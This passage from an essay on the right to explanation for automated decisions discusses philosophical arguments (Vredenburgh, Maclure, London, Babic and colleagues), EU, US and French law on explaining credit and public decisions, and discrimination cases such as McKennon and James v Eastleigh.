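Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, is concerned with people in April's position, who, unlike Herbert, don't get to decide. She begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know or contest a verdict that nobody explains. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and challenge mistakes and unfairness. She thinks people have a right to the explanations they need for this when an institution has power over them that they can't realistically avoid.

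Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to question whether it is enough to give people evidence that something has gone wrong. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer turned him down. They had all used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the US agency that enforces employment law.

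Most people don't have easy access to legal advice, so someone who learns only that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not see what is wrong with that. If the employer also has to say that it treats credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, she can object that they are a poor one. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to give both the rule they applied and the normative reasons for it.

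A person affected by a decision doesn't usually ask for the decision-maker's motivating reasons, or for a detailed account of how a program handled each file. For example, the Australian government used a program to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would have appeared to earn $1,000 every fortnight, including when she was out of work and entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing anything more about how the program had handled their own cases.

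A simple rule offered as an explanation may misdescribe a complicated model, as it did for the applicant who relied on a straight-line approximation, paid off £10,000 and still didn't get her loan. An accurate explanation written for each person would cost the institution too much, and many people wouldn't understand it. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people use them, much as a welfare caseworker can tell someone which signature she forgot. She would rule out any opaque system that distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, and leaves them no chance to understand how to comply.

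*No right to an explanation* denies that there is such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh's own proposal gives one reason to doubt the right. Experts who see many files can find unfair patterns that no single applicant could, and once they are doing this, it is less clear that the applicant needs an explanation to be protected from unfairness. An inspector who compared the test results of people with and without a psychiatric diagnosis might have done more for Behm than a letter defending the test. But even with inspectors, an applicant deciding whether to clear her debts or look for a better-paid job before she reapplies has to know what the lender will count. Vredenburgh's argument therefore seems stronger for rules that people must plan around than for detecting discrimination.

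### Reasons that citizens can assess

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power must be justified in terms of *public reason*, meaning considerations that citizens with different religions and moral outlooks could all reasonably accept. Jocelyn Maclure applied this idea to AI in 2021. As Da Silva reports, Maclure wants the law to make organisations show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. A judge works within a system of hearings and appeals that brings reasons into the open, even though her mind may be as hard to inspect as a neural network. Maclure thinks opaque AI lacks a comparable system.

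Da Silva replies that in medicine it does. The makers of a new tool typically have to test it in clinical trials, satisfy an ethics board and get a regulator's approval. A public health service may then assess its costs and benefits, and doctors who use it have to follow professional guidelines. Some tools skip some of these stages, and Da Silva wants stricter checks, such as regular audits after a tool goes on sale. But at each stage somebody has to give reasons for allowing the tool, without having to explain its inner workings. Da Silva imagines a tool that has outperformed the average healthcare provider on many groups of patients. If SHAP gave an odd explanation of which inputs mattered, Da Silva would investigate further but leave the tool on the market.

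This reply is convincing for decisions to *use* a tool, at least for the lower-risk tools that Da Silva mainly defends, but less so when the tool decides who gets something scarce. For such decisions, Da Silva relies on a standard from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, which requires decisions to be public, to rest on grounds that those affected can accept as relevant, and to be open to appeal. Da Silva thinks a health service using opaque AI can meet this standard. But if nobody can identify the grounds on which a program ranked a patient, it is hard to see how the patient could judge their relevance or what she would say in her appeal.

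A test result also shows only that a system does well by some measure, and people can disagree about the measure. A lender could train its model to predict profit instead of repayment, and the model might then favour people who regularly incur late fees. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that organisations should have to account for their own systems even where democratic laws already regulate them. Legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and having to give an account forces an organisation to spell out its goals. Da Silva could agree, because a lender can defend its goal without explaining its model's weights. The lender can also test whether the score depends on grounds most citizens would reject, such as religion, and show that it doesn't. Public reason seems to require the lender to do both, which is more than reporting accuracy but less than explaining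 how the model reached each decision.

### What testing can replace

Alex John London had argued more generally in 2019 that good test results can make up for a missing explanation. Doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing exactly how they work. Patients would have been much worse off if medicine had waited for the mechanism. According to London, they could also lose out if hospitals insisted on AI that people can explain, because the most accurate systems often aren't the easiest to explain. (This conflict may shrink as researchers build better simple models.)

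London's argument depends on being able to see whether a treatment worked. In a drug trial, researchers observe both the patients who take the drug and those who don't, but a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to her. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants and approves 700, and 95% of those repay. If 90% of the other 300 would also have repaid, the lender has turned away 270 good borrowers to avoid 30 defaults. If only 40% would have, it has turned away 120 to avoid 180. Its repayment records would be the same in both cases. The lender could find out which is true by approving a random sample of the people its model rejects, much like a clinical trial. Herbert's company has the same problem. It never learns how the people it rejects would have done in the job, so the record of 100 disagreements that would help him may not exist.

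A patient and her doctor also usually want the same thing, and the patient can decline the drug. A loan applicant wants something different from the lender and can't opt out of the lender's decision, so a model that reliably serves the lender may do nothing for her. London's argument is therefore much better suited to detecting tumours than to hiring or lending.

### The charge of a double standard

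Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that we demand so much of machines because we overestimate how transparent people are. Hill opposes their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, after setting it out in two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if it is, then it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent.

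The second premise is doubtful even if we grant the first. If people and machines are equally opaque, perhaps we should demand more of both. We might also have grounds to demand more of the machine. One model can decide every application a bank receives, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the applications he handles. A model is also easier to test. An engineer can change the postcode in 10,000 files overnight and compare the scores, but an officer who kept getting the same file with a different address would soon notice. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends higher standards of transparency for algorithms in certain kinds of situation.

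As for the first premise, experiments on self-knowledge suggest that people understand their own reasons less well than we assume, but better than sceptics claim. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that we don't depend on what decision-makers tell us, because we also know a good deal about the norms and habits that shape human decisions. If a whole branch has always marked down one district, an investigator can discover this even if none of its officers could have told her. Most of us don't have this kind of background knowledge about neural networks.

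Peters gives a different reply in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, which concerns what people do after they give a reason. Suppose the officer tells his manager that he refused the applicant because of her car loan. This is false, but having said it, he now has to act consistently with it. The next week, a man from across the river applies with a worse default. The officer would previously have approved him, but now he has to either refuse him or explain the difference. His false account of the first decision thus becomes a fair guide to later ones. In Brandom's terms, the officer has undertaken a commitment and is honouring it.

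An explanation tool has no such effect. The lender's formula gives the next applicant the same score whether or not anyone has calculated an attribution of −5 for debt. Peters warns that people may still treat the tool's output like a person's reasons and expect the system to stick to it.

Peters claims only that giving reasons *frequently* changes people's conduct in this way. That change doesn't help the first applicant, whose explanation is still false. An officer who wants to hide a prejudice may also learn which reasons his manager accepts and look for one in every file, so the effect presumably depends a lot on whether anyone keeps a record and compares cases. An organisation can also regulate a machine that doesn't regulate itself as the officer does. If the lender announces that it doesn't hold people's addresses against them, it can test the formula, find the 15 points for a favoured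 postcode, and remove them.

### Whether language models keep to their reasons

A language model differs somewhat from an explanation tool because the reasons it writes become part of the text it continues from. The experiment with transplanted reasoning suggests that these reasons could affect its later answers in the same conversation. They wouldn't affect the next conversation unless the software copied them into it.

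Recent experiments have come close to testing whether models keep to the reasons they give. Muhammad pressed Claude Sonnet on a single opinion but didn't give it a series of cases to decide. In the experiment with randomly chosen preferences, the models' reports came to fit their choices. Peters describes the reverse, where choices come to fit the report.

To test this directly, we could give a model 200 loan files, each in a new conversation, and count how many of its decisions fit the rule "refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income". We would then have it decide and explain one further case, and give it the 200 files again, with that case and explanation before each one. Suppose the explanation cites the 40% rule, and the share of decisions that fit the rule rises from 70% to 90%. The model might be following the rule because it gave it as its own reason, or it might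 follow any rule that appears in the conversation. To tell these apart, we would also need a run in which the user states the rule and the model doesn't. If the share rose to 90% there too, we would have no evidence that it mattered whether the model had given the reason itself. The lender might not mind, since it could put the rule in the model's instructions every time, but then the lender would again be regulating the model's decisions.

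### Justification instead of explanation

Where we can't get a system's motivating reasons, Babic and colleagues say we should ask for normative reasons that justify its decision. They compare this to an appeal court. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the reasons she gave are sound. He doesn't ask what motivated her, even if he suspects that she tends to favour the police because she used to be a prosecutor.

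Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, whom a program has placed low in the queue for a kidney. He needs a moral defence of his place, which an output from LIME or SHAP wouldn't give him. The defence would cover how badly he needs the kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and whether his race played any part. Babic and colleagues doubt that we can or should automate moral reasoning, so they think people should write such defences. They also point out that we can understand a system perfectly and still have no reason to trust it. If an otherwise fair program reduced the chances of anyone who drove a red sports car, finding this out would make us trust it less.

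But we can't always judge whether an outcome is justified without knowing what produced it. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 in which 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, come before 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. They find this very hard to justify, but they allow that someone might defend it if the order came from a lottery. If that defense works, whether the queue is acceptable depends on how it was produced. A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so we can infer from the queue alone that it didn't come from one. With a less extreme queue, we would have to find out how the program arrived at it.

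The proposal also has trouble when a sound justification hides a bad motive. Suppose the officer refuses an applicant because of her postcode but cites her car loan, and a review panel correctly agrees that the car loan justifies the refusal. She still has a legitimate complaint, because he would have approved someone with the same record and a better address. Knowing his motive would also let the panel predict what he will do when someone from her district applies with a clean record, which it can't do from the justification alone.

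Babic and colleagues can answer part of this, because they would also look at the pattern of decisions. In one of their examples, doctors in a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first, and so refuse Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy might still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but not if the doctors fail to recognise illness in the Black patients. A similar comparison would expose the officer if he had decided enough cases, but a handful would be too few.

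In a footnote, Babic and colleagues concede that an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, but they call such cases extreme exceptions. If only the quality of the stated reasons matters, it is unclear why a bribe should matter. Presumably it does because a bribed judge would have ruled the same way if the evidence had pointed the other way, so her reasons are sound only by luck. The same is true of an officer who would have refused the applicant even with a spotless record. The exception therefore seems to cover ordinary prejudice as well as corruption.

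We can repair the proposal by adding the test for being right for the right reason, which is that the decision changes when the facts that justify it change. The lender can apply this test to a scoring program without settling whether the program has motivating reasons. It removes the car loan from the applicant's file and sees whether the program now approves her. If the program still refuses her, removing the car loan wasn't enough to change the decision, and the lender should change the postcode as well and test again. The applicant can't run this test herself, because the lender has the model. If she suspects that the lender would rather not know the result, she needs someone independent to have access to the model.

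## What do laws require when they ask for an explanation?

In the EU, if a program refuses someone a loan, she can demand an explanation of how it used her data. In the United States, a lender must give a refused applicant its main reasons, whether a program or a person made the decision. French public bodies may not leave a decision entirely to a program they can't explain. Each law specifies who must explain what, but we have to work out which kind of reason would satisfy it.

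### A phone contract for €10 a month

When a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company responsible for the data to give that person, if she asks, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

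A mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The firm had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already said enough.

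CK went to court again, and the second court found signs that the firm's explanation was false. The score it had sent her suggested very good credit, yet the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. An expert advised the court that CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the firm to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

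The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that she had to be able to understand which of her data the firm had used. A firm must explain even a complicated system, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The diagram that Lucie's bank shows her in Cappelen and Dever's story would therefore fail. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

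The words "actually applied" matter most for CK. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the assessment behind the refusal, and why that assessment differed from the flattering score it had sent her. So the GDPR requires a faithful explanation that gives explanatory reasons. The firm doesn't have to show that its factors were good grounds for refusing anyone a phone contract. The explanation is meant to let CK contest the decision, and she can then argue about the grounds herself. Vredenburgh thinks institutions should also give the normative reasons for their rules.

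A letter would probably not be enough if it told our applicant only what income would have got her the loan. She must also be able to understand which of her data the lender used, including her postcode. The ruling gives less guidance about short explanations that distort a complicated model, such as the one that led an applicant to pay off £10,000 for nothing.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A firm that claims secrecy must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. CK may therefore never see the evidence that would show whether her explanation is true, but a judge can examine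 it for her. This partly addresses the Vienna court's worry that firms could give false information undetected.

The GDPR right has a large gap, because it is only guaranteed when the decision is fully automated. The Court narrowed the gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the result. But if a loan officer really does weigh the score against other things before he refuses someone, she may have no claim under this rule. (The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but as Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August, the European Parliament was still considering them.)

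### When a person makes the final decision

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. Someone can use it if an organisation made a decision about her based on output from certain high-risk systems, the decision affected her seriously, and she thinks it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, rather than the company that built it, must explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

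Article 86 covers high-risk systems with the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. Systems for running critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are on the list but exempt from Article 86. According to Kowalski, the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, so the lender can't avoid that classification by having a person approve each decision. It could avoid it if the system only did something minor, like sorting documents into folders. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for many fully automated decisions.

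This article can call for two kinds of reason. Whatever made the system give the applicant a low score is an explanatory reason. The considerations on which the loan officer acted are motivating reasons, and the main elements of the decision seem to include them. The officer may be wrong about his own motivating reasons. If he says that the score was one factor among several, the lender can check how often he has departed from it. An officer who followed the score in 998 of his last 1,000 cases probably gave little weight to anything else, although he might also have agreed with it each time for his own reasons.

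It isn't clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this year's amendments kept it except where a provision has its own date. Article 86 has no date of its own, so formally it now applies. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The amendments don't settle whether this also delays Article 86 in practice. A lender could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems for the article to cover, and an applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems it means.

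They may also exempt many existing systems for longer. If a high-risk system was already in use before December 2027, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A lender that leaves its present model unchanged might therefore not have to give an explanation under Article 86 even in 2030. Public authorities' systems have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

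### The principal reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the requirement that a lender "must disclose the actual reasons for denial" and not leave out any principal reason. In practice, lenders give no more than four. An official sample form suggests wording such as "length of employment", and the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

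The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a program makes the decision. The notice must give the officer's motivating reason, so if he acted on the postcode, a notice that cites the car loan is false. For a scoring program, the actual reasons are the factors that lowered the score enough to matter, which are explanatory reasons. A lender can therefore comply without knowing whether its program has motivating reasons.

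The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to find the principal reasons for a low score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For our applicant, the comparison with all applicants gives the same figures as the earlier feature attribution. For the other comparison, suppose that those who barely passed have the same average income and debt as she does, but 80% of them live in favoured postcodes, so they average 12 points for postcode while she gets none. They score 32 on average, just above the pass mark of 30.

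| Factor | Her points compared with all applicants | Her points compared with those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | 0 |
| Debt | −5 | 0 |
| Postcode | −9 | −12 |

In the first comparison she falls furthest behind on income, and in the second she falls behind only on postcode. This lender could list all three factors in its notice, and it should mention postcode whichever comparison it uses. But if a model uses 300 factors and the notice has room for four, the choice of comparison can determine which factors it lists. Barocas and colleagues add that it's unclear whether lenders use either method.

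Neither method shows the applicant what would have got her the loan. Barocas and colleagues think the two types of explanation serve different purposes. Principal reasons show her what the lender held against her, a little like a justification, while a counterfactual shows her what to do next. A counterfactual can still mislead her if acting on it changes something else in her file, as when taking a better-paid job shortens her length of employment. A notice that lists only "income" doesn't imply that a particular change would get her the loan, but it is also much less useful for planning.

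The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, applied the duty to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their model is too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that they can't just tick the nearest item on the sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit because of what she buys, "purchasing history" is generally too vague. The Bureau can withdraw guidance like this, as it did with dozens of documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether these circulars still stand before relying on them. Even if they were withdrawn, lenders would still have to give the actual reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

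### Programs that change their own rules

In France, the strictest limits apply to public bodies. A 2018 law allowed them to make some decisions about individuals entirely by algorithm. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in its decision of 12 June 2018 (no. 2018-765 DC), but set conditions. The authority must have enough control over the algorithm, and over any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and intelligibly how it was applied to her. It therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

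This still permits machine learning. Suppose a benefits office trains a model on old cases, tests and approves it, and then leaves it unchanged, so that it doesn't revise its own rules while in use. If the model instead adjusted itself every night to the previous day's cases, the office couldn't let it decide anyone's benefits alone unless officials controlled and approved the adjustments. An office that used a fixed neural network would still fail the first condition if it couldn't say how the network had treated a particular person.

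French law also handles secrets differently from the GDPR ruling, under which a court would judge how much CK may see. If a French authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't base a decision about an individual solely on that algorithm. It can keep the secret, but an official has to take part in the decision.

Explaining how the algorithm was applied requires explanatory reasons. But a public body must also act within the law, so it must be able to show that it was entitled to apply the rules in its algorithm. If it lets a program change those rules unsupervised, nobody with the authority to adopt the new rules has done so. This seems to me a good reason to treat public bodies more strictly than private lenders, who can mostly choose their own criteria.

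### What giving reasons is for

These laws assume that an explanation will do the person some good. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt this. They start with the places where the law already requires people to give reasons, such as courts and government agencies, and find that doing so has four functions:

1. It improves decisions, since someone who has to write down her reasons is likely to think more slowly and avoid conclusions that she couldn't defend.
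2. It supports due process, by letting people see what they have to argue against and whether an appeal is worth making.
3. It respects people as agents who can understand and criticise what others do to them.
4. It strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons.

They argue that explanations from AI tools serve only the fourth. The prospect of a later explanation doesn't make a program slow down or worry about its reputation, so the explanation can't improve the decision. Tools such as SHAP produce approximations that few people without technical training can read, so they are of little use in an appeal. They also question whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's agency, but don't settle the matter.

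Even an empty explanation can make a decision easier to accept. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren cite an experiment in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an uninformative justification. They also cite a 2017 survey of several hundred papers, which found that research on making systems more transparent had levelled off or declined, while research on using explanations to increase trust or persuade people had grown. In their other paper, *Lost in Translation* (2023), they warn that tools which build trust without serving the other functions of explanation could be used to manipulate people.

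This is a strong argument against assuming that any explanation is better than none, but it is less convincing about the quality of decisions. Having to write to her won't make the program reconsider her postcode, but it might make the lender do so. If the lender has to put "your postcode" in 10,000 letters, someone will probably ask how journalists who see them will react, and whether the accuracy gained by using postcodes is worth it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow for effects on the people around a system but suspect that they are weaker than the effects on a human decision-maker. I think they may sometimes be stronger, because removing one input from a program changes every later decision, while a loan officer who has to justify himself can just choose his words more carefully.

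Their point about due process also depends on the type of explanation. Hardly any applicants could use a SHAP chart, but most could use the kind of counterfactual that the Court suggested for CK. A counterfactual helps only if it is true, so it matters that CK did not have to trust the firm's account, because an Austrian court could question it.

### The institution's reasons

A different objection to opaque systems is that they have no motives to report. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argued in 2023 that the law governing public bodies requires motivating reasons. We can ask an official for hers, so on their view she isn't a black box in the relevant sense.

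Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that this law is about whether the institution's decision is justified, not about the mind of whoever made it. Suppose an official refuses a building permit because the plans break a height limit. If the applicant asks why, the official should point to the limit and the plans. Her mood and her opinion of the building don't matter. Slosser and Olsen conclude that an opaque AI system could comply if the justifications it produces are as good as an official's. They think the law requires decisions to be explained and reviewed partly because people tend to invent flattering explanations for their own choices.

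Their view works well when the law leaves no choice. If someone's income is above the limit for a benefit, she isn't entitled to it, whatever led the official to refuse her. It works less well when an institution could lawfully have decided either way. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The Court accepted that the government could lawfully ask the question and that a good enough justification was available. But it still wanted the real reason, and it sent the decision back because the one the government gave, that it needed the answers to protect minority voters, appeared to have been invented afterwards.

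Slosser and Olsen could reply that the Court was looking for the department's reason rather than one man's private thoughts, since they allow that an institution can have motives of its own. But their test would then be harder to pass, because an institution's justification would have to be the one it acted on, not just the best that someone could write later. The EU and US credit rules are also stricter than their view suggests, since the rules require the procedure "actually applied" and the "actual reasons".

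### Fired for one reason, defended with another

Discrimination law shows most clearly why a good justification may not be enough. After the *Nashville Banner* newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon, aged 62, she sued for age discrimination. While questioning her, the newspaper's lawyers learned that she had copied confidential documents, and the newspaper said it would have dismissed her for that anyway. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the copying limited what she could recover but didn't defeat her claim, because the newspaper couldn't have dismissed her for something it didn't yet know.

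McKennon's copying was a normative reason for dismissing her, but it wasn't the newspaper's motivating reason. If only the quality of the justification mattered, the newspaper should have won. Slosser and Olsen are writing about public bodies, not employers, so the case doesn't refute what they say about permits. But extending their standard to hiring or lending would be a mistake. A language model that reads a rejected applicant's file and writes the most defensible case against her does what the newspaper's lawyers did, but for every applicant and before anyone has complained.

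Some discrimination law does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim for free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The council only meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords considered the criterion it applied rather than why it had chosen it. They ruled that the council had discriminated by sex, because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

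A scoring program can fail this test even if it has no attitudes. If the lender's formula gave men five extra points, an investigator could change the sex in a woman's file and see whether she got the loan. The test is harder to apply to postcodes, because the formula has no ethnicity entry for the investigator to change. In the swimming case, pension age matched sex exactly for anyone between 60 and 64, so the Lords could treat pension age as a stand-in for sex. A postcode where 70% of people belong to one ethnic group doesn't match ethnicity exactly.

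Such a case may fall under rules on indirect discrimination, which Americans call disparate impact. These apply when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, and the organisation then has to justify the practice, for instance by showing that it predicts how well people do the job. Slosser and Olsen's approach fits these rules well because they don't require anyone to prove a motive. Under American rules against *intentional* discrimination, however, someone has to show why the organisation acted as it did. If a program has no motives, they have to examine the motives of the people who chose its inputs and approved it. Those people might have picked postcodes to keep out an ethnic group, or they might have had no such aim, and the program might have learned the pattern from old decisions by prejudiced officers. The program's output could be the same in both cases, so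 a court could not tell which had happened from an explanation of the output alone.

To check whether postcodes are standing in for ethnicity, the lender usually needs data on ethnicity, which European data protection law restricts. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, and its 2026 amendments extend this permission to organisations that use those systems and to other kinds of AI. The use must still be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards, which according to Kowalski include disguising people's identities and deleting the data after use.

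Discrimination cases also count against Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' claim that AI explanations serve only the decision-maker's authority. In many American employment cases, the employer has to state a lawful reason for its decision, and the employee then tries to show that this reason is a pretext. She might point to colleagues who did the same thing and kept their jobs. Even a false reason can therefore help her, because it gives her something specific to disprove. If the lender says it refused our applicant because of her income, she can ask whether it approved people who earned no more than she does, had similar debts and lived across the river.

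But she has to suspect something first, and a fluent letter that names a sensible reason may persuade her that there is nothing to look into, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear. She also can't see other people's files, so she will need a court or regulator to make the comparison. The comparison will only work if the lender has kept her file and the version of the model it used to refuse her. If the lender has retrained the model, a test of the new version might show that her postcode makes no difference, even though it was the reason for her refusal.
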